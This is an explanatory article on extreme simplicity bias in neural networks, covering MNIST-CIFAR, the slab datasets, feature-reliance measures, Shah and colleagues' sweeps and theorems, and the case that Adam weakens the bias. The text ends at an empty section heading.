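# How Training Choices Weaken or Strengthen Extreme Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks

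## What extreme simplicity bias is and how it is measured

Extreme simplicity bias is a behaviour of trained neural networks in which the output depends only on the simplest feature that predicts the label, and stays the same when someone scrambles harder features that predict it equally well. The usual example is MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. The network has to sort the images into two classes, one with a zero above a car and the other with a one above a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built this dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained standard image classifiers on 50,000 of the images, and found that the classifiers relied only on the digit. Replacing the car with a truck did not change the output. Yet the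 classifiers could also learn from the photographs. GoogLeNet, for example, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Simplicity bias in general is a broader and milder idea than the extreme form. It is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions, and many researchers credit it for large networks working on new data at all. The extreme form is a worry because the simple feature may be a shortcut, which predicts the label in training but not in later use. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient training itself produces the extreme form, or only some ways of doing it.

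### Training by gradient descent

In this literature, a feature is any part or property of the input that helps predict the label, such as the digit, the photograph, or a single number in a synthetic dataset. A neural network is a function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a score for each label. The training loss measures how badly those scores fit the labels of the training examples. It is close to zero when the correct label of every example scores much higher than the other labels. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

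Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, write the update in the standard way, which in full is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell\big(f(w; x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

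Here $w$ is the network's weights, $f(w;x_i)$ is its output on example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. $B$ is the batch size, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training data. Shah and colleagues used 50,000 examples and a batch size of 256 on one of their synthetic datasets, so an epoch took about 196 updates. They used a learning rate of 0.1 and trained for at most 500 epochs, stopping early if the loss fell below 0.01.

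A common intuition for why this procedure might stop at the digit is that an example the network already classifies well produces a very small gradient (Yunis, 2026, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*). Once the digit has brought the loss on an image near zero, that image hardly changes the weights, so the network may not go on to learn the photograph. This intuition is not a proof, but it suggests studying learning rate, batch size and optimizer, which all change how the weights respond to small gradients.

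### What makes one feature simpler than another

The definition of "simple" must not depend on which feature the network ends up using, or the claim that networks prefer simple features becomes circular. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature.

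They illustrate this with three one-dimensional building blocks, where each piece of the boundary is a cut point on a line. In the linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. The noisy linear block is the same except that a fraction $p$ of the examples fall at random between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of label. Half of those land on the wrong side of zero, so the best accuracy from one cut is $1 - p/2$, or 95% at the default $p = 0.1$. The $k$-slab block arranges the two classes in $k$ alternating stretches along the line. With three slabs, negatives occupy the middle and positives both ends, so separating them takes two cuts. Five slabs take four cuts, and seven take six.

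A synthetic dataset then gives each example one number per block, fifty by default.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | one linear block | 5-slab blocks |
| Noisy LMS-7 | one noisy linear block (95% accurate) | 7-slab blocks (100% accurate) |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab block | 7-slab blocks |
| MS-5 | none, all equally simple | 5-slab blocks |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | photograph |

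Shah and colleagues randomly rotate the synthetic data, so no single input coordinate is the simple feature and the network has to find the right direction. MS-(5,7) contains no linear feature, so if a network still relies on the 5-slab block there, it prefers the simplest feature available, not just linear ones.

MNIST-CIFAR fits the definition less closely. The digit corresponds to the linear block because a straight boundary can separate zeros from ones, but nobody has counted the pieces that a boundary between cars and trucks would need. The claim that the photograph is harder rests on a very plausible analogy with the slabs. Other researchers define simplicity differently. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures based on low-dimensional projections of the input and on how linear the decision boundary is, and proposes one based on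 frequency. Results under one definition may not hold under another.

### Scrambling a feature to measure reliance

A network's reliance on a feature is how much scrambling or contradicting that feature changes the network's output. To measure it, Shah and colleagues replace one feature in each test example with the same feature from another, randomly chosen example, and leave everything else unchanged, including the label. The replacement looks ordinary but carries no information about the label. The network's accuracy on these altered examples is called the randomized accuracy for that feature. With two equally common classes, accuracy drops to 50% if the network depends only on the scrambled feature and stays the same if the network doesn't use it.

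But accuracy registers only changes big enough to flip an answer, so they also report a randomized AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve comes from ranking the test images by their score for "truck" and moving a threshold down the ranking. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that belong to the truck class, and recall is the share of that class that is above the threshold. A perfect ranking has an area of 1.0, and a random one has an area of about 0.5 when the classes are equal in size.

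An invented example shows why the second measure is useful. Let $d$ be +1 if the digit is a one and −1 if it is a zero, and let $c$ be +1 if the photograph shows a truck and −1 if it shows a car. One network outputs the score $2d$ and so has extreme simplicity bias. Another outputs $2d + c$, which uses the photograph but gives the digit more weight. Both predict "truck" when the score is positive, and both correctly classify all 1,000 test images, 500 from each class. Scrambling the digits gives about 500 images a digit of the wrong class. Both networks get exactly those images wrong, because the sign of $2d + c$ is always the sign of $d$.

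| Measure | Score $2d$ | Score $2d + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, digits scrambled | 50% | 50% |
| AUC, digits scrambled | 0.50 | about 0.83 |
| Accuracy, photographs scrambled | 100% | 100% |
| AUC, photographs scrambled | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Scores, photographs scrambled | unchanged | half move from ±3 to ±1 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two networks, although only one of them ignores the photograph. Their AUCs differ when the digits are scrambled, and their raw scores differ when the photographs are scrambled. Shah and colleagues checked all of these. For ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the AUC was 0.50 with digits scrambled and 1.00 with photographs scrambled, and on MNIST-CIFAR the distribution of scores hardly changed when they scrambled the photographs. This is good evidence of real invariance to the photographs, and better evidence than in much of the later literature.

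Later work has kept the general idea but varied the test. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) treats MNIST-CIFAR as an established benchmark and randomizes each half in turn. Yunis swaps the digits instead of randomizing them, so that every image gets a digit of the opposite class. In a small fully connected network after ordinary training, this produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs had no effect. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, train on digits accompanied by one bright pixel whose position also indicates the class. They then test on images where the pixel indicates a neighbouring class, so that no answer can match both the digit and the pixel, and score the answers against each separately.

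A third variant replaces the digit, which is the simple feature, with a black square. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the square is not neutral, because a one has fewer white pixels than a zero. A network that still relies on the top half of the image may therefore classify the square as a one.

The most common measure in this later work is worst-group accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the lowest test accuracy across all groups, where a group is usually one combination of label and simple feature. MNIST-CIFAR has four groups: zero with car, one with truck, and the two mismatched pairs. If the photograph sets the label, a network that relies on the digit gets the matched groups right and the mismatched ones wrong. Its average accuracy over equal groups is 50%, and its worst-group accuracy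 is 0%. The invented network with score $2d + c$ also has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, even though its score depends on the photograph as well as the digit. A worst-group accuracy of zero therefore shows that the simple feature dominates, but not that the network ignores the harder one.

### What a network encodes and what its output uses

A network computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and output. Its final score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. If the weights on photograph-related activations are tiny, or their contributions cancel out, the network can hold plenty of information about the photograph that has little or no effect on the score. Encoding is how well someone can read a feature from the activations, whether or not the feature affects the score.

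The standard tool is a probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the network's activations, without changing the network, to predict one feature. The probe's data must not let one feature predict another. On ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images, a probe for the photograph could score 100% by using only the digit. Springer and colleagues therefore train and test their probes on balanced data, in which every combination of features is equally common, and report the error rate.

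Last-layer retraining is closely related to probing. Kirichenko and colleagues replace the output layer with a new one, fit by logistic regression on a small balanced dataset, and leave the layers below unchanged. In effect, the probe becomes the new output layer. Worst-group accuracy before retraining reflects the features the original output layer used, while worst-group accuracy afterwards reflects the features available in the activations.

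A network can encode a feature that its output barely uses. In Kirichenko and colleagues' ColorMNIST experiment, each of five classes of digits has its own colour, and in the strictest version the colour matches the class in every training image. A small convolutional network trained on these images had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%, but reached 77.3% with a new last layer. The network had encoded the digits' shapes well enough to classify most of them, even though its output relied on colour. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Izmailov and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, also by replacing the last layer. This result is weaker evidence about training on biased data, because their network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, before training on Waterbirds.

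A probe can also succeed simply because features learned for one purpose often work passably well for another. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on the digits alone and then fitting a new last layer to classify the other half of the image. Accuracy was 61.4% when that half was a car or truck photograph and 92.1% when it showed a coat or a dress. A network trained on complete MNIST-CIFAR images, in which digit and photograph always agreed, did about as well on the photographs as the digits-only network, so it had apparently learned little about them.

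Yunis found something similar in five networks that still relied on the digit. A probe on their middle layers was 65% accurate, though Yunis thinks this figure is probably too high because the probe was so large. Springer and colleagues report a much higher accuracy of 87.3% for a photograph probe on a three-layer network, which was trained by SGD on the same kind of images and had a test error of 0.1%. The set-ups differ in too many ways to say which figure is typical.

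A poor score after last-layer retraining, on the other hand, may understate what the network encodes. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the method remains susceptible to the spurious correlations it is meant to remove.

### Redundant data and conflicting examples

In Shah and colleagues' version of MNIST-CIFAR, the digit and the photograph always indicate the same label. The data is fully redundant, meaning that each feature alone predicts every training label correctly. A network that uses only the digit can therefore bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero.

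Suppose instead that in 5% of the images, called conflicting examples, the digit indicates the wrong class and the photograph the right one. In a dataset of 50,000 images, a network that uses only the digit gets all 2,500 conflicting examples wrong, so its loss cannot approach zero. These examples keep producing large gradients until the network either uses the photograph or memorizes them one by one. The intuition about vanishing gradients no longer applies, at least to those images.

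Kirichenko and colleagues showed how much this matters by training the same architecture at several levels of agreement between digit and label. At 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR was 0%. At 99%, one conflicting example in a hundred was enough for a new last layer to classify the photographs almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 95% agreement between the simple feature and the label. It found a worst-group accuracy of 0.81% for SGD, which rose to 71.04% after last-layer retraining.

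Many of the later studies of training choices use data with conflicting examples. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made these 2.5% of the training set in two digit datasets and 10% in a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. Waterbirds has 240 conflicting examples among its 4,795 training images, or about 5%. The original claim mainly concerned fully redundant data, with the noisy linear block as the chief exception. In the later studies, a training choice may reduce reliance on a shortcut by helping the network learn more from the conflicting examples, which fully redundant data does not contain.

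There are three main views on how training choices affect extreme simplicity bias. The first, which originated with Shah and colleagues, is that the bias is a property of gradient training that persists under the usual changes to architecture, optimizer and regularization. Vasudeva and colleagues argue that the bias depends on the training procedure, and that networks trained with Adam use richer features than networks trained with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that the effect of a training choice depends on the data, so an optimizer that performs better than another when the shortcut is weak can perform worse when the shortcut is strong.

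## The view that the bias is a robust property of gradient training

On this view, a network trained by gradient descent from random weights ends up using only the simplest sufficient feature, under almost any ordinary choice of architecture, optimizer and regularization. Most of the evidence comes from Shah and colleagues, who repeated their scrambling test across many such choices and found extreme simplicity bias every time. They also ran an experiment in which ignoring the harder features lowers accuracy, and proved a theorem about a small network. Other researchers have since extended the theory to infinitely wide networks and to data with a few conflicting examples.

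### Sweeps on fully redundant data

Shah and colleagues first varied the architecture. On their synthetic datasets, they trained one- and two-layer versions of fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which slide small filters along the input) and GRUs (which read the input as a sequence). On MNIST-CIFAR, they trained four standard image networks. They then varied the classes in MNIST-CIFAR, the optimizer, the regularization and the number of features. Several of these tests use LMS-7, which is LMS-5 with seven slabs instead of five.

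| What varied | Data | AUC, simple feature scrambled | AUC, harder features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolutional and GRU networks | LMS-5, MS-(5,7) | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | MNIST-CIFAR | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |
| The same four networks, three choices of classes | MNIST-CIFAR | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |
| SGD, Adam and RMSProp, each with four activation functions | LMS-7, MS-(5,7) | 0.495–0.502 | about 1.0 |
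| Dropout of 0, 5% and 10%, with two strengths of weight decay | LMS-7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 to 10 input dimensions, 1 to 6 harder features | LMS-7 | 0.50–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 249 harder features against one simple one | synthetic | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Every network in the table therefore depended on the simple feature, and ranked the examples just as well after Shah and colleagues scrambled all the harder features at once.

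The optimizer result is the most surprising of these. Adam and RMSProp divide each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still change a lot. If networks neglect harder features because their gradients are small, these optimizers should help, but they didn't in this experiment. All 24 combinations of optimizer, activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input) and dataset produced the same result. But Shah and colleagues ran this sweep on only one fully connected network, with two layers of 100 units, and only on synthetic data. Later experiments with Adam on other data gave different results.

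Shah and colleagues' regularization sweep covered dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which should discourage the network from depending on any one of them. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. The sweep included dropout rates only up to 10%, and many practitioners use much higher ones, so it provides little evidence about heavy dropout.

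Two checks make the sweeps more convincing. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the synthetic data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the harder features were learnable. In the test with 249 harder features, using them could also have made the network much more robust. A decision boundary that used all 250 features could lie on the order of $\sqrt{250}$, or about 16, times as far from the data as one that used a single feature. The network had one layer of 2,000 units, enough to represent such a boundary, but it still used only the simple feature.

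Shah and colleagues also looked for small input changes that each flip a network's answers on most examples. If a network depends on only one feature, the smallest such change should alter little besides that feature. In the changes they found, the linear feature accounted for 99.6% of the size on LMS-5, the 5-slab feature for 99.9% on MS-(5,7), and the digit for 99.3% on MNIST-CIFAR. These results agree with the scrambling results but come from a test that doesn't use scrambling.

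### When the simple feature is the worse one

In fully redundant data, a network can ignore the harder features without doing worse in training. The sweeps therefore don't rule out a weaker interpretation of the bias, in which networks rely on the simple feature only because it's good enough.

To test this, Shah and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 examples from the noisy version of LMS-7, in which the linear feature can give at most 95% accuracy and each of the 49 seven-slab features can give 100%. In about 4,000 of these examples, the linear feature carries no information about the label, and about 2,000 of those are conflicting examples. To bring its loss near zero, a network has to learn the conflicting examples without relying on the linear feature.

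They trained six fully connected networks, with one or two layers of 100, 200 or 300 units, and searched over four settings of SGD for each:

| Setting | Number of values | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Batch size | 4 | 4 | 256 |
| Momentum | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Weight decay | 3 | 0 | 0.0005 |

Momentum adds part of the previous update to the current one. The grid has 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 180 combinations. Each run lasted at most 10 million updates, which is 1,000 passes through the data at batch size 4 and 64,000 passes at batch size 256. Runs stopped early if the loss diverged or fell below 0.01.

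For each network, Shah and colleagues picked the combination with the best accuracy on separate validation data. The six selected networks had test accuracies between 94.0% and 94.9%, about what the linear feature alone allows. Scrambling that feature reduced accuracy to between 49.7% and 49.8%, so the networks were getting nothing useful from the slabs.

This is much stronger evidence than the sweeps on redundant data. Here the harder features are better than the simple one, the training loss rewards using them, and the search favours any network that does. A single success among the 180 combinations would have had close to 100% validation accuracy and would have won. The grid also includes a combination that is known to work on the slabs alone. With a learning rate of 0.3, batch size 256, momentum 0.9 and weight decay 0.0005, all six networks reached about 100% test accuracy once the linear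 feature was gone. With the linear feature present, that combination did no better than the rest. (One of the six winning combinations has a learning rate of 1.0, which is outside the grid as described, so the real search was apparently a little wider.)

The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the linear feature allows, so they had memorized most of the conflicting examples, which that feature gets wrong. Memorization removes the pressure to learn a better rule because a memorized example produces hardly any gradient, but this may not fully explain why the networks didn't learn the slabs. Shah and colleagues left stronger weight decay out of the grid because it held both training and test accuracy at 95%, even after 10 million updates. Those networks could not memorize the conflicting examples, and they still didn't learn the slabs. However, strong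 weight decay may also have hindered learning the slabs, since a boundary with six cuts probably needs larger weights than a boundary with one.

Shah and colleagues did not vary the amount of training data in this experiment, though the amount may matter. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the labels that the rule fails to predict. More complex rules take longer to describe but leave fewer labels unexplained. The theory therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and Marty and colleagues found this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. Shah and colleagues' 40,000 examples may therefore have been too few for their networks to move to the complex features.

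A rough count makes that doubtful. The noisy linear feature leaves about 4,000 labels undetermined, which take about 4,000 bits to write down. A 7-slab rule has five more cut points than a linear rule, and describing those extra points might take 100 bits. An ideal compressor would have switched to the slab rule long before 40,000 examples. Either a network needs far more bits to represent the slab rule than this estimate, or gradient descent does not find the shorter description here.

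Shah and colleagues did not test Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on Transformers and simple logical functions of a few input bits. In that work, the Transformers' simplicity bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets that the models failed to learn from.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

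Averaging the outputs of several networks often improves accuracy, because different networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tried this on noisy LMS-7 data, raising the noise to 50% so that the linear feature gives at most 75% accuracy. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the linear feature and got the same examples wrong. On MS-5, where all the features are equally simple, different networks relied on different slabs, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved accuracy by about 15% and 20%. The random starting weights therefore influenced which feature a network used when all the features were equally simple, but not when one was simpler than the rest.

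Adversarial training makes the small change to each training input that raises the loss most, then trains the network on the result. This ought to favour using many features, since an attacker would then have to change all of them. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features, where a network has to use both kinds to withstand changes larger than 0.30. With changes of up to 0.25, networks with 1,000 units per layer became fully robust by combining several 5-slabs, but still ignored the 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

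On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images from almost zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. The evidence for this is weaker than for ordinary training. Their table lists accuracies near 50% with the photographs scrambled, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. But the column is probably mislabeled and gives results for scrambled digits, because it also shows about 50% for ordinary SGD, which contradicts the rest of the paper. Even if the digits were scrambled, a network that used the photograph but gave the digit more weight would also score 50%.

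### Why a linear feature grows first

Shah and colleagues' theorem gives a mechanism for the bias in a very simple case. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and $d$ input coordinates. The first coordinate is the simple feature and equals $y$. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 when the label is −1 and randomly +1 or −1 when the label is +1. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. The other $d-2$ coordinates are random noise.

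The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,x_i\Big)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with zero, so a unit is active only when its weighted sum is positive. The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, and training changes only the weights $w_{ij}$, which start at small random values. Training uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, which falls as the output moves towards the correct label and is zero once $y f(x)$ reaches 1.

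At the start every output is close to zero, so every example contributes to the gradient. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes unit $j$'s weight on coordinate $i$ by $\eta v_j$ times the average of $y x_i$, counting an inactive example as zero. For the linear coordinate, $y x_1$ is always 1 and about half the examples are active, so the weight changes by about $\eta v_j/2$ at every step.

The pushes on the slab coordinate's weight nearly cancel. Negative examples have $x_2=0$ and contribute nothing. Positive examples are split evenly between +1 and −1, so half push the weight up and half push it down. A small net push remains because a unit with a slightly positive slab weight is active slightly more often when $x_2$ is +1. This net push is proportional to the slab weight, which starts out tiny.

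After $t$ steps, the linear weight is about $t\eta v_j/2$ and $y f(x)$ is about $t\eta/4$ on every example. At $t=4/\eta$ the loss would therefore reach zero. The proof stops just before this point, where with high probability

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

The $O$ notation means "at most a constant times". The linear weight is roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the slab weight, ignoring constants and logarithms, so with 10,000 input coordinates it is around 100 times as large. The network's error on new data is already very small after a number of steps that does not grow with $d$.

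The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, trained on large batches of fresh examples, and only until the loss reaches zero. Training with the hinge loss naturally ends there because the gradient vanishes, but the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use never quite reaches zero, so training can keep changing the weights. The simple feature is also easy to use in the theorem's setting, where the two classes are 2 apart on the linear coordinate and only 1 apart on the slab coordinate. However, Shah and colleagues say that the result also holds when the linear gap is much smaller than the slab gap, and in their experiments the two gaps are usually equal.

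The theorem's mechanism also cannot explain the results on MS-(5,7). Slabs are symmetric around zero, so the pushes cancel for the 5-slab feature just as they do for the 7-slab features, yet the networks still relied on the 5-slab feature rather than the 7-slab ones.

### Wider networks and longer training

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) studied a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained on the cross-entropy loss in infinitely small steps. Their data can have any number of features, which are independent of one another given the label. Only one feature, the linear one, separates the classes with a single cut, though at least one other can separate them with several. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear feature.

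This is exact invariance, whereas Shah and colleagues proved only that the other weight is relatively small. The result describes the limit of training, so the bias in this setting is not just due to stopping too soon. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that such networks converge to a maximum-margin solution, which makes the output favour the correct label as strongly as possible for a given total size of weights. Using every feature would put the boundary further from the data, but it would also take weight that the network can use more efficiently on the linear feature.

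The theorem behind that argument assumes that the classes are at least 2 apart on the linear feature, while on every other feature some positive and negative examples are no more than 1 apart. It doesn't cover the case that worries people most, where the simple feature separates the classes only narrowly and the harder features would be much safer to rely on. Morwani and colleagues also proved a weaker result for networks whose weights barely move from their starting values. That result needs an even larger gap on the linear feature and shows only that the predicted label doesn't depend on the other features, though the score still might.

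They tested the idea on real images by training a small network on the activations of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They then looked for a few directions in the activations that determined the small network's answers. On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 94.2% when they kept one direction and scrambled everything else. On Waterbirds, it fell from 91.9% to 91.5% when they kept three.

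These results fall short of extreme simplicity bias in two ways. First, scrambling the other directions changed the scores by 25% to 39% across the four datasets, so the output still depended on them. Second, a direction in a trained network's activations is not necessarily a simple feature of the image, since it could combine information about the digit and the photograph.

### A shortcut that sometimes fails

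Neither theorem includes conflicting examples, but LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) add them in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, every input is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own, so a network has to combine them. A third input is a linear shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, the conflicting ones. The network has one hidden layer, and SGD trains both layers on a fresh batch at every step, using the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy.

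LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that SGD learns the shortcut first. Early in training, both features grow at a similar percentage rate, but the shortcut's initial push is about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger because the shortcut is directly correlated with the label. Later, the network uses the shortcut to classify most examples confidently, so those examples produce very small gradients. The XOR feature also needs gradients to grow, so it almost stops growing. This proves a common intuition about vanishing gradients, at least for this network.

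By the end of the training steps that the theorem covers, the network's accuracy is close to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and close to 0% on the conflicting ones. By then it has seen enough data that it would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent. However, the theorem covers only a set number of steps, and it assumes that the share of conflicting examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

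LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the network can learn XOR later if the conflicting examples make up a large enough constant share of the data. The shortcut's weight then grows too large and starts to shrink, because the errors on conflicting examples begin to outweigh the small remaining gains on the others. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps. With enough conflicting examples, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The shortcut remained in a separate set of units.

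They have no full proof of this, but they do solve a simplified model with a single unit. If the shortcut has already reached its stable size, the XOR feature catches up with it after about

$$t^*=\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\log\!\big(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/s_0\big)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*},\qquad \gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

steps, where $s_0$ is the initial size of the XOR feature. With a learning rate of 0.05 and $s_0=0.001$, which are close to the values in their simulations, the formula gives these times:

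| Conflicting examples | Steps until XOR catches up |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 370 |
| 1% | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | about 11,400 |

These times leave out the steps the shortcut takes to reach its stable size, and the model ignores interactions between units, so the trend matters more than the exact numbers. As the share of conflicting examples approaches zero, the waiting time grows without limit, and on fully redundant data the model never learns XOR. This supports the view that the bias is robust for redundant data, but weakens it for data in which the shortcut sometimes fails.

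It also raises a puzzle about the noisy-linear experiment, where 5% of the examples were conflicting and 10 million updates were not enough. A 7-slab feature may be much harder to learn than XOR. Memorization may also explain the difference. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network never saw the same example twice, so it couldn't memorize the conflicting ones, while Shah and colleagues' networks saw the same 40,000 examples at least hundreds of times in a full-length run. Running the noisy-linear experiment on fresh data would help distinguish between these explanations.

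### How far the claim reaches

Shah and colleagues built all of their datasets to control which features were present and how simple each one was. They only conjecture that the same problems occur more widely. One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS supported publication but declined to raise the paper's score because other reviewers thought some of its claims were too broad. The concern seems fair, since a digit stacked on a photograph is an unusually clean shortcut. It is always present, always in the same place and easy to tell apart from the rest of the image.

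Their standard training also left out data augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and recolouring of images that many practitioners use routinely. On the redundant data, training stopped once the loss fell below 0.01, so those sweeps don't show what much longer training would do. Yunis also reports that one can find networks that use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR by treating the strongest directions in the weights as the most important features.

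Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the failure of their 180 combinations does not prove that SGD and its variants can't reduce the bias. The search covered fully connected networks with at most two hidden layers, one dataset and one optimizer. It is good evidence that tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay of plain SGD doesn't help on that problem, but it does not show whether Adam would do better when the simple feature sometimes fails.

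## The view that the bias depends on the training procedure: the case from Adam

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different settings of its weights. On fully redundant MNIST-CIFAR images, it can bring the training loss close to zero by using only the digit, only the photograph, or both. The setting it ends up with therefore depends on the starting weights and the update rule. If so, extreme simplicity bias is partly a result of using plain SGD, and a different update rule could weaken it without any change to the data or the architecture.

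Vasudeva and colleagues make the most direct case for this view by comparing SGD with Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. They start from an earlier result about linear classifiers whose classes can be separated by a straight boundary. Gradient descent tends towards the separating weights with the smallest sum of squares, while Adam tends towards those whose largest weight is as small as possible.

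For example, suppose every input is $(2,1)$ when the label is +1 and $(-2,-1)$ when it is −1. Both coordinates predict the label, but the first has twice the range. To score at least 1 in favour of the correct label, the weights must satisfy $2w_1+w_2\ge 1$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.4, 0.2)$. Adam's solution, which minimises the largest weight, is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. Both classify every input correctly, but Adam's gives the second coordinate as much weight as the first.

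### How Adam equalizes the steps

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. If $g_t$ is the weight's gradient at step $t$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t+\epsilon}},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta_1^{s}\,g_{t-s}}{\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta_1^{s}},\qquad \hat v_t=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta_2^{s}\,g_{t-s}^2}{\sum_{s=0}^{t}\beta_2^{s}}$$

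The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how quickly old gradients lose weight in the averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. RMSProp divides in the same way but uses the current gradient in place of $\hat m_t$.

If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero, the averages contain only the current gradient. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the update is then the learning rate times $g_t/|g_t|$, which is the sign of the gradient. This simplified method is called sign descent. It moves every weight the same distance at each step, however small the weight's gradient.

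Suppose the gradient stays at 0.5 for a weight on the simple feature and at 0.01 for a weight on the harder one. After ten steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights have moved by 0.5 and 0.01. After ten steps of sign descent with a learning rate of 0.05, both have moved by 0.5.

The slab feature in Shah and colleagues' theorem would benefit in the same way. The net push on a slab weight is tiny, but in a unit with a positive output weight it always points away from zero. The slab weight therefore grows as fast as the linear one under sign descent.

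This works only if the weak gradient keeps its direction from one batch to the next. Suppose a gradient averages 0.01 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $\hat m_t$ is about 0.01 and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ about 0.1, so Adam moves the weight by only about a tenth of the learning rate per step. Small batches should therefore weaken the effect. On synthetic data, Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam learned a less curved boundary with batches of 50 than with the whole training set, though still a more curved one than SGD.

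Adam also has no information about which feature is harder. It helps whichever feature has the weaker gradient, and that can be the shortcut.

### What the theorems say

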